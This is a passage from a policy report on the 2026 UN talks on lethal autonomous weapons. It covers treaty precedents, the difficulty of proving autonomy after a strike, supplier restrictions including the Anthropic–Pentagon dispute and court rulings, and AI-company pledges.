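| Red Cross and campaign groups | Negotiate | Binding | One year |
| Conference president | Negotiate | Binding protocol | Two years |
| United States | Hold talks on an instrument | Non-binding | Five years |
| Mandate adopted | "Elaborate by consensus" | Undecided until at least 2028 | Two years |

Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The substitute wording can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The mandate on autonomous weapons is weak because it does not commit anyone to a binding result or to any particular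 prohibition, and because any of the CCW's 128 parties can still block the text in 2028.

The subject also became narrower. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report carried by Head Topics, describes a draft that proposed negotiating a protocol. The protocol would mainly codify existing law but could develop further rules "where appropriate". Under the adopted mandate, new rules could be introduced only as "other possible measures".

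### Who wanted binding rules and who objected

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations before the conference, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

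In September Russia's delegate told the other members that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He added that autonomous weapons had advantages that could reduce the harm from their use, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.

The American statement at the same meeting was more guarded and neither endorsed nor rejected a treaty. The United States asked for several years of work on how existing law applies, with more sessions each year. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times before the conference, describes the plan for a five-year process towards a non-binding agreement. Apart from Reuters' reporting, the best evidence for Israel's position is its October vote at the United Nations against negotiations.

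Press accounts differ on the positions of Britain, France and Germany. The Guardian lists all three among the opponents of a new binding law, along with South Korea, Japan and Turkey. NPR, as relayed by IBTimes UK, puts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating one. Reuters, citing Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, reports that all three wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave its legal form open. France's official statement in September fits the Reuters account best, because France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work towards one that everyone could support.

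Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less willing to blame one country alone, saying "nobody's innocent". One veto is enough to stop a proposal, so a government that shares Russia's objections can keep quiet and let Russia take the criticism.

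### How states voted at the General Assembly

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, so a recorded vote there shows each government's position even when another state objects. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first two results below come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the third comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

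| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Support for the expert group's work |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The October 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, the UN's disarmament committee, on which all member states sit. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. India, which had opposed the committee's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023 (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution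 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), did not vote against this one.

Support hardly fell when the request became more demanding. The 2025 resolution did not call for negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) complained. Human Rights Watch says the 2024 resolution contained no negotiating mandate because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The United States did not vote against the 2024 resolution, but it voted against the stronger one two years later.

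Some of the 163 states that voted in favour may not be ready to accept a treaty. An "instrument" could be a set of guidelines, and only about 100 countries supported binding rules a month later. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 such parties in August.

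China's position is the hardest to interpret. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW, and The Guardian reports that it said it supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one. In October it abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes this as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China risks little by favouring a protocol in a forum where it can block any text it dislikes, especially if Russia is likely to block the protocol first.

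### The precedent of the blinding laser protocol

The CCW has once banned a weapon before armies deployed it widely. In October 1995, its first review conference adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus. The same conference failed to agree on landmines, and that failure helped push the landmine campaign out of the CCW.

The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to someone wearing ordinary glasses. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight.

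The protocol allows most military lasers. An army may use them to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or destroy an enemy's optical equipment. The protocol does not prohibit accidentally blinding a gunner with a laser aimed at a tank's sight, although parties must take feasible precautions against permanently blinding people. It also does not prohibit developing, making or storing blinding lasers.

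Armies accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly because they gave up little. They already had many ways to stop an enemy soldier, and they kept the lasers they valued. They also had reason to fear the weapon, because in 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes several kilometres away, and cheap copies might have blinded the pilots of richer countries. Meanwhile, the International Committee of the Red Cross had collected medical evidence, and Human Rights Watch had publicised American laser programmes.

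The United States changed its position shortly before the conference. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the next month it cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. The United States did not join the protocol until 2009, 14 years after it changed its policy. This is some evidence that public pressure can influence a state that has a weapon, and better evidence that the pressure works when the state can do without the weapon.

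The precedent is less useful for autonomous weapons because they are harder to distinguish from permitted weapons. A ban that depends on what a weapon is "specifically designed" to do suits a device with one unusual purpose. A software update can let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets, so a ban on systems designed to be autonomous would be easy to evade. The expert group's capability test avoids this problem, but it covers far more of what armies already own or plan to buy, so they will want more exceptions.

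The Red Cross has proposed two fairly narrow bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and one on those designed or used to attack people. The first resembles the laser ban most closely, because a commander has little use for a weapon that might strike anything. Yet Brazil complained in September that the agreed elements no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. If states could not reach consensus even on keeping that recognition, the second ban has poor prospects in the CCW, because it would require armies to give up much more.

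### Why the landmine strategy transfers poorly

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They conclude that campaigners have relied too heavily on a strategy that worked for simpler weapons.

A mine is an object that campaigners can show at a press conference, whereas autonomy is a function that many different weapons can have to different degrees. Campaigners against mines could also point to thousands of injured civilians, while campaigners against autonomous weapons began by warning about future harm. Few generals thought mines decisive, but many expect autonomy to make their forces faster and cheaper and to keep drones working when an enemy jams their radio links.

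Rosert and Sauer also doubt the argument that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That argument worked against mines because mines will never be able to do so. A computer program might, and a campaign based on its mistakes would become less persuasive as the program improved. They recommend emphasising human dignity, since even a machine that kills the right person does not understand what it is doing. They also suggest demanding that humans keep control over the use of force, instead of trying to define and ban a category of weapon.

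The negotiations since then partly support them. All parties, including Russia and the United States, could agree on a text with human control and judgement as a central part. But the final text no longer mentioned ethics, and it left governments free to disagree about what control requires. Turkey recorded its view that control need not be direct or constant. A requirement this flexible is easier to negotiate than a weapons ban, but it gives critics fewer specific commitments to hold a government to.

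Campaigners say that armies have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine, but experts cited by DPA said in November that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. A drone's wreckage rarely shows whether it was operating autonomously, so the campaign may struggle to link injuries to autonomy even if there are many victims.

### The case for leaving the CCW

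Human Rights Watch argues that deciding by consensus has let a few military powers control the outcome. Its *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate. The group prefers the General Assembly, which includes the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW and can consider human rights, ethics and proliferation as well as the laws of war. Some of those states resent being left out. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because the closed negotiations had excluded several states that are not parties.

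Willing states can also make a treaty quickly. They signed the landmine ban about 14 months after Canada's invitation and adopted the cluster munitions ban about 15 months after the first conference on it. By contrast, the CCW's next decision on the legal form of an instrument will come 14 years after its first meeting on the subject. Delay favours the states that are building the weapons, because every year they have more equipment and doctrine to protect.

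The November conference gives little support to the argument that staying in the CCW might embarrass states that use their vetoes. On this argument, if Russia blocks a text that almost everyone else supports, it attracts some of the stigma that the treaty was meant to create. Russia was isolated over the observers from the first morning, but it kept objecting until the last night. Its conduct also made the American delegation look cooperative, although the United States wanted a non-binding text. The October vote did more to expose individual governments, because each of the five opponents had to vote against the text under its own name.

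### The case for staying

In September, Singapore made the main argument against moving the talks elsewhere. Its delegate said binding rules would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities did not join. South Korea also wanted all major states in the process, and India warned against "parallel" sets of rules. These arguments are convenient for governments that would rather not have a treaty soon. But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks.

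The choice depends on how many attacks a strict treaty would prevent by military powers that don't join it, and how many its members would otherwise have carried out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the powers would carry out 90 of every 100 unlawful autonomous attacks and all other states the remaining 10. A mild protocol that everyone joins prevents 15 of the 100. A strict treaty without the powers prevents all 10 of its members' attacks, so it does better if it also prevents more than 5 of the powers' 90. If its members would never have carried out such attacks, it must prevent more than 15 of the powers' 90 to do better.

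If the protocol merely repeats existing law and prevents 2 attacks instead of 15, even a small effect on states that stay out would justify a separate treaty. Supporters of the CCW therefore need to show that its members can agree on something that changes what armies do, and the cuts made in September weaken their case.

A separate treaty could also leave states with two competing sets of rules. The military powers could adopt a looser standard in the CCW and cite it when criticised under the stricter one. The United States does something similar with landmines, as Pete Hegseth's 2025 memo shows. The two regimes can also obstruct each other. In 2011 the United States and other holders of cluster munitions supported a CCW protocol that would have banned older models and allowed newer ones. About 50 states, many of them parties to the full ban, helped to defeat it because they thought it would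 legitimise the weapons it allowed. This protected the norm against cluster munitions but left the holders with no new legal restriction on even the older models.

### Routes that combine the two

Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that already favour negotiations would be enough. But the conference must adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus. Article 8 would probably get negotiations started but leave each state able to veto the protocol.

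The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can get around that veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at the end of its negotiating conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States helped shape the treaty, voted for it and signed it, but never ratified it, so including a major power in the negotiations did not make the country a party.

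Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text with the military powers, then put it to a vote if one or two of them block it. The powers would still have two years to weaken the draft, as they did in September. Supporters can limit this by deciding beforehand which provisions they will not give up, such as the ban on unpredictable weapons. Their threat to leave will also be more believable if a government has already offered to host a conference by the time the group makes its recommendation in 2028.

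## What could restrain makers and users of autonomous weapons outside a treaty

Suppose in 2028 the supporters of binding rules give up on consensus and adopt a treaty by majority vote that bans weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The United States, Russia and Israel stay out. The members could pressure these countries in the same ways that earlier campaigns pressured states with mines and cluster munitions. Stigma would probably work less well than it did against mines, because a country outside the treaty could plausibly deny having used the banned weapon.

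### Why autonomy is hard to prove after an attack

A drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person or software chose the target, because the same drone can follow an operator's commands or search for targets on its own. An army could also show inspectors one version of the software and load another after they leave.

The best-known allegation of autonomous weapons use comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone that way. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, and outsiders still cannot tell which account is right.

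In a hypothetical strike, a drone hits a van near a front line and kills four civilians. The army that launched it says an operator mistook the van for a military vehicle. The following records would help test that claim.

| Record | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Mission file | The army | The area, time window and types of target the drone could attack |
| Operator's console log | The army | Whether someone marked the van, and when |
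| Video and link log | The army | Whether the operator could see the van |
| Onboard log | The drone's memory, if it survives | When the software detected the van and locked on |
| Software and settings record | The army, perhaps the manufacturer | Whether the search mode was switched on |
| Orders | The army | Who authorised that mode |

When a drone strikes a van, the crater and the victims look the same whether a person or software chose the target, but logs can help show which did. If the console log shows that an operator marked the van at 14:06:50, jamming cut the link eight seconds later, and the drone struck at 14:07:10, a person chose the target and software finished the attack. If the link failed at 14:02 and the onboard log first records the van at 14:06, the software probably chose it.

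The accused army holds nearly all of this evidence, and a state outside the treaty has no duty to hand it over. Enemy radio operators may have noticed that no control signal reached the drone in its last minutes. But that doesn't prove the drone chose its own target, because some drones in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, and an operator may have picked the target before the signal was lost.

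When the landmine test (B > S × p) is applied to autonomous weapons, p, the chance of exposure, is the chance that investigators trace the strike to the army multiplied by the chance that they then prove that the weapon acted autonomously. With invented values of 0.8 and 0.2, p is 0.16. If S is 10, the expected damage is 1.6, compared with 8 for mines in the same limited war, so an army with a B of 4 would use the weapon.

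Campaigners would have better evidence of what armies buy and plan. Manufacturers advertise autonomy because customers pay for it. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary for a Canadian think tank, Hiebert describes Pentagon plans, set out in a January 2026 memo, to use software agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". But a government that publishes such plans is unlikely to feel much shame about them. Hiebert also quotes a Russian diplomat who said in a 2023 UN debate that many delegations prioritized human control, while Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

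Voluntary commitments on military AI have lost support too. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused.

### Banning attacks on people or banning autonomy

A ban on all autonomy in weapons would cover the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, which have an automatic mode because a human may react too slowly. Navies have relied on these guns for decades and would not give them up, and campaigners do not ask them to. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls for bans on systems that target people and on systems that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for rules on the rest, such as limits on where and how long they operate.

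Of the two bans, the one on targeting people is closer to the landmine ban because it defines the banned weapons by what sets them off, in this case signs of a person, a particular individual or a group. States could keep missile defences and weapons that target tanks, so they would give up less by joining. They would also not need to agree first on how much human control is enough.

In the hypothetical van strike, if the army had set the drone to attack vehicles, the software would not have been looking for people, even though the strike killed four. To establish a violation of the narrower ban, investigators would have to prove both that the software chose the target and that it was searching for humans. They could test a captured drone by showing it human shapes, but an army can add the ability to recognise people later by retraining the software. The narrower ban therefore makes it easier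 to recruit members and to criticise a manufacturer's brochure, but harder to prove that a single strike broke the ban.

An army at war would also give up a useful capability under the ban. Both sides in Ukraine use small drones to chase individual soldiers, and jamming gives them a strong reason to automate the chase.

### What armies have and have not been shown to do

Press reports often call a drone autonomous when software controls only part of its flight. The difference matters because the treaty would allow most of what armies now do.

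| Function | What a person still decides | Evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | The target and the attack | In use in Ukraine |
| Guidance over the last stretch | The target | In use in Ukraine |
| Software that helps to plan strikes | Whether to approve them | Reported in American operations against Iran |
| Search and attack | The area and type of target | Claimed for a Russian drone, without a publicly proven strike |

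A pilot can mark a target on a screen, and software then keeps the drone on course over the last stretch after jamming cuts the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She wrote that Ukraine had not yet achieved full autonomy on the battlefield.

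The strongest claim of autonomous attack concerns Russia's V2U drone, which Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 could search for and select targets by itself. The service had wreckage to examine, but it also had an interest in publicising Russian misconduct. Its finding about the drone's capabilities does not establish whether a person or the drone chose the target in any given attack. A News notes more generally that public information often leaves the human role in individual attacks unclear.

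China's programme is further from battlefield use, as far as outsiders can tell. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests made since 2022. They found prototypes of systems to pilot combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

Bondar's figures suggest that an army gets much of the benefit of autonomy from functions that leave the choice of target to a person. Letting software choose may still add only a modest advantage, which would make restraint easier. But a drone that can follow a marked tank already has the camera and processor it needs to look for one. An outsider could honour the ban for years and then drop it with a software update, whereas Finland will need about two years to start making mines again.

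### Which parts members could withhold

An attack drone needs motors, batteries, a camera, a radio and a small computer that can recognise objects. China makes most of the world's small-drone parts, and American companies design many of the best processors. If neither country joins the treaty, outsiders could get almost everything they need without buying from members. Some specialised parts come from states that might join, such as the infrared detectors made by Lynred in France, but a buyer that accepted lower quality could use Chinese ones.

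Sanctions on Russia show how hard it is to withhold parts from a weapons maker, even when the main supplier cooperates. Ukraine's military intelligence said that the computer in Russia's V2U drone was a Chinese product built around a processor from the American company Nvidia. Such processors sell for a few hundred dollars and fit in a pocket. They also run factory robots and delivery machines, so a seller cannot tell from an order for a hundred of them what the buyer will build. Software is even harder to withhold, since anyone can download a free program that recognises objects and retrain it on drone footage.

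A dominant supplier can still disrupt a manufacturer. When China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, in October 2024, the company rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect to find new suppliers until the following spring. The episode shows that withholding parts can delay a manufacturer by several months, and that China, which abstained in the October 2026 vote on autonomous weapons, has more power to do this than any likely coalition of treaty members.

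### What allies could ask for

Members that fight alongside the United States would need a rule like Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, which allows joint operations with states that keep the banned weapon. Applying it would raise a new practical difficulty, because a Canadian officer can usually find out whether an American aircraft carries cluster bombs but might not know whether a drone will choose its own targets. Allies would have to ask before each operation and decide whether they may pass on images or locations that the drone could use to choose them.

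A treaty member could restrain manufacturers more precisely through its purchases. It could buy American drones only if the manufacturer removed the search mode, made the drone wait for an operator's confirmation and kept a log that nobody could alter. Updates would need the same checks, because a new version could restore the search mode.

These conditions would ensure the buyer's compliance but might not change what the American military gets. If the Pentagon wants the search mode, the manufacturer will sell one version abroad and another at home, provided the foreign sales cover the extra cost. The log might be a more useful side effect, because a company that has built one for ten foreign customers may leave it in every drone, giving the home army a record of who chose each target. A parliament or court in a state outside the treaty could demand that record, even though the treaty's members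 could not.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented attempt by a supplier to limit autonomous weapons was made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, which began supplying US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

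In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened otherwise either to declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

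Anthropic's objection was narrower than the campaigners'. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might "prove critical" to national defence, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. He offered to work on making it more reliable, and to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. These grounds for refusal would disappear once the AI became reliable enough. Rosert and Sauer warned of a similar problem with campaigns based on machines' mistakes.

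In the government's view, a private company was trying to control military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

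Anthropic's rival OpenAI filled the gap the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims stronger safeguards than Anthropic's and says OpenAI's technology will not direct autonomous weapons. The published contract language allows use for all lawful purposes, and bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve each target. The wording therefore leaves more room for autonomous weapons than Anthropic's terms did.

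OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model, which runs on remote servers with the company's own safety software. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Remote hosting makes it hard for a drone that has lost its link to use the model. It does less to prevent the model from choosing targets and sending them to weapons that are still connected, so the safeguard depends on OpenAI detecting such use and being willing to stop it.

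In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the broad penalties were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another vendor. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model after delivery, so its limits on military use were purely contractual.

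The federal appeals court in Washington ruled differently on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's systems and from contractors' defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even without a bad motive.

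Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. The majority's reading might also cover OpenAI's safety software, even though the Pentagon agreed to that software in advance.

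Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, while the request was still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from obtaining advanced AI on the terms it wanted. Refusals can prevent this only if every capable supplier refuses. If five companies could do the work and each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. In practice it would be lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University whom Hiebert quotes, calls this "a race to the bottom".

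After Anthropic's refusal, Hegseth's department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Hiebert cites press reports that American forces used the model in operations against Iran hours after Hegseth's announcement, for tasks including intelligence assessments and strike planning. A supplier whose product an army uses daily can therefore cause some delay by refusing, though Anthropic had offered to avoid any disruption and could not have recalled the model.

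After refusing, Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Textron gave up cluster munitions when foreign orders fell and some investors shunned it, so political and commercial pressure both favored restraint. Anthropic's largest potential military customer, by contrast, punished it for restraint, and the other companies could see this when they negotiated their own terms.

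The dispute also concerned a kind of AI that many autonomous weapons do not need. A drone can recognise tanks with a small vision program that runs on a cheap processor, and dozens of companies can write such a program. Refusals by the leading AI developers would matter more for software that plans campaigns or coordinates many weapons at once.

A treaty could make it easier for suppliers to refuse by binding all those in a member state, so that none loses business to a domestic rival. It would not help these companies, because they are all American and the United States is outside it.

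### Public opinion and the claim that existing law is enough

In a survey that Ipsos ran for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, about six in ten adults across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and about one in five supported it. Ipsos did not ask respondents what they would give up to prevent their use.

Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) suggests that public opposition to autonomous weapons is conditional. In his survey experiments, Americans became more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when they would protect American troops. A government outside the treaty would make the same arguments. Public opinion could still act as a restraint after a visible disaster, such as a drone attacking a school with no operator in contact,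 but only if investigators could show what had happened.

The United States and Russia say that such a disaster would already be illegal. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Many states also review new weapons for legality before using them. On this view, a new ban could lead to more deaths if it kept armies from using software that made fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers.

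Stop Killer Robots replies that a commander cannot make these judgements without understanding the system and limiting where and how long it operates, and that nobody may be clearly responsible when it goes wrong. The reply is strongest on details that the general rules do not settle, such as how long a drone may search, how large an area it may cover, and when a person must confirm the target. Two armies can therefore both claim to comply while exercising very different degrees of control.

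The landmine ban was easier to check than the general rules of war, but a ban on autonomous attacks would not be unless it also required armies to keep records like those in the van example. Non-signatories that say they already obey the law could adopt the record-keeping rule without joining a treaty or giving up any weapon. They would lose some secrecy, and they would have to show the records to someone outside the chain of command.

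## Whether public pressure and pledges restrain frontier AI companies

Rebel armies, like companies, cannot join treaties. Soon after states adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, a non-governmental organisation called Geneva Call set out to get armed groups to commit to the same ban. Its work is the closest precedent for getting dependable promises from AI companies.

### How armed groups renounce landmines

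An armed group renounces antipersonnel mines by signing a "deed of commitment", the text of which is published by Geneva Call (2023). The group agrees not to use, make, store or transfer the mines. It also agrees to admit inspectors, give its fighters the necessary orders and punish those who disobey. The cantonal government of Geneva keeps a copy of the deed.

Geneva Call turns away armed groups that probably could not keep a Deed of Commitment. According to *What are the Deeds of Commitment?*, a group needs a chain of command that reaches every level, and Geneva Call's staff need unimpeded access to its territory. The group must also accept the whole text of the deed unchanged. Staff first raise suspected violations in private, and would report them publicly only if a group persistently refused to deal with serious ones. That has never happened, so nobody knows how well the threat of exposure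 restrains groups.

By January 2019, Geneva Call had worked with more than 120 armed groups, and over 60 had signed at least one of its deeds, which cover mines and other subjects such as child protection. The deeds do not restrain groups that refuse to sign. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) reports more than 2,000 incidents in Myanmar, where both the army and armed groups had increased their use of mines. Six groups there had signed the mine deed years earlier.

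### How one side's promise affects the other's

In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues model a government and a rebel group fighting each other. The government first decides whether to join the Mine Ban Treaty, and the rebels then decide whether to sign the deed. If only the rebels sign, the government gets a second chance to join. Finally, whoever has signed decides whether to comply, without knowing whether the other side will.

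A government gains reputation, r, by joining first, and loses 2r if it refuses after the rebels sign. Suppose r is 4 and the government loses 6 by giving up mines. Joining first would leave it 2 worse off, so it waits. Once the rebels have signed, it would lose 8 by refusing, so it joins. The rebels' signature can therefore change the government's decision when the loss from giving up mines is between r and 2r.

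In the model, the rebels sign because they want the government's mines gone. They gain from signing if the harm those mines do them, multiplied by the chance that the government will keep its word, exceeds the value of their own mines. If the government has already joined, the rebels have no reason to sign, since they benefit from its restraint anyway.

Sudan seems to fit the model, since its main rebel movement signed in October 2001 and the government joined the treaty two years later. But the rebels had already stopped using mines, and the researchers had only eight observations for analysing how governments respond to a group's signature.

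Gleditsch and colleagues had more data on whether signatories kept their promises. In a simple comparison for the years up to 2009, governments that had joined the treaty used mines less than those that had not, while signing the deed seemed to make no difference to armed groups. They then analysed the decisions to sign and to use mines together, to allow for differences between those that sign and those that don't. In this analysis, the treaty's effect on governments was no longer statistically significant, but armed groups that had signed the deed were significantly less likely to use mines. This effect probably didn't show in the simple comparison because the groups that signed were otherwise more inclined to use mines.

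The finding about governments is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect shrank only from −0.65 to −0.55, while its standard error nearly doubled, so the treaty may well have had an effect that the data could not detect. The finding about armed groups also needs caution, because the data included bombs set off by remote control, which the deed does not ban.

The researchers suggest that armed groups may comply because signing gives them rare international recognition, or because they are vulnerable to monitoring. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* adds that much of the groups' power comes from the support of surrounding communities. AI companies already have recognition, so a campaign to restrain them has to find something else they need.

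### Three appeals to AI developers and governments

| Date | Request | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | An international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 | More than 200 scientists, politicians and others |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | Scientists and public figures, later joined by many thousands of others |
| July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI development | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies |

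Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that no government would permit. The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines called for them to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left governments to choose the lines. In early December 2026, governments had still not agreed on such red lines.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised the October statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Signers wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

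AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be used if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

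The open letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

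As with the weapons treaties, the stronger text deterred those with the capability it would restrict. No major developer signed the October statement, which called for a ban. Two signed the July letter, but it did not oblige them to slow down.

### Who could put pressure on a developer

Employees have the most direct influence, because a few thousand people have the skills the companies compete for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

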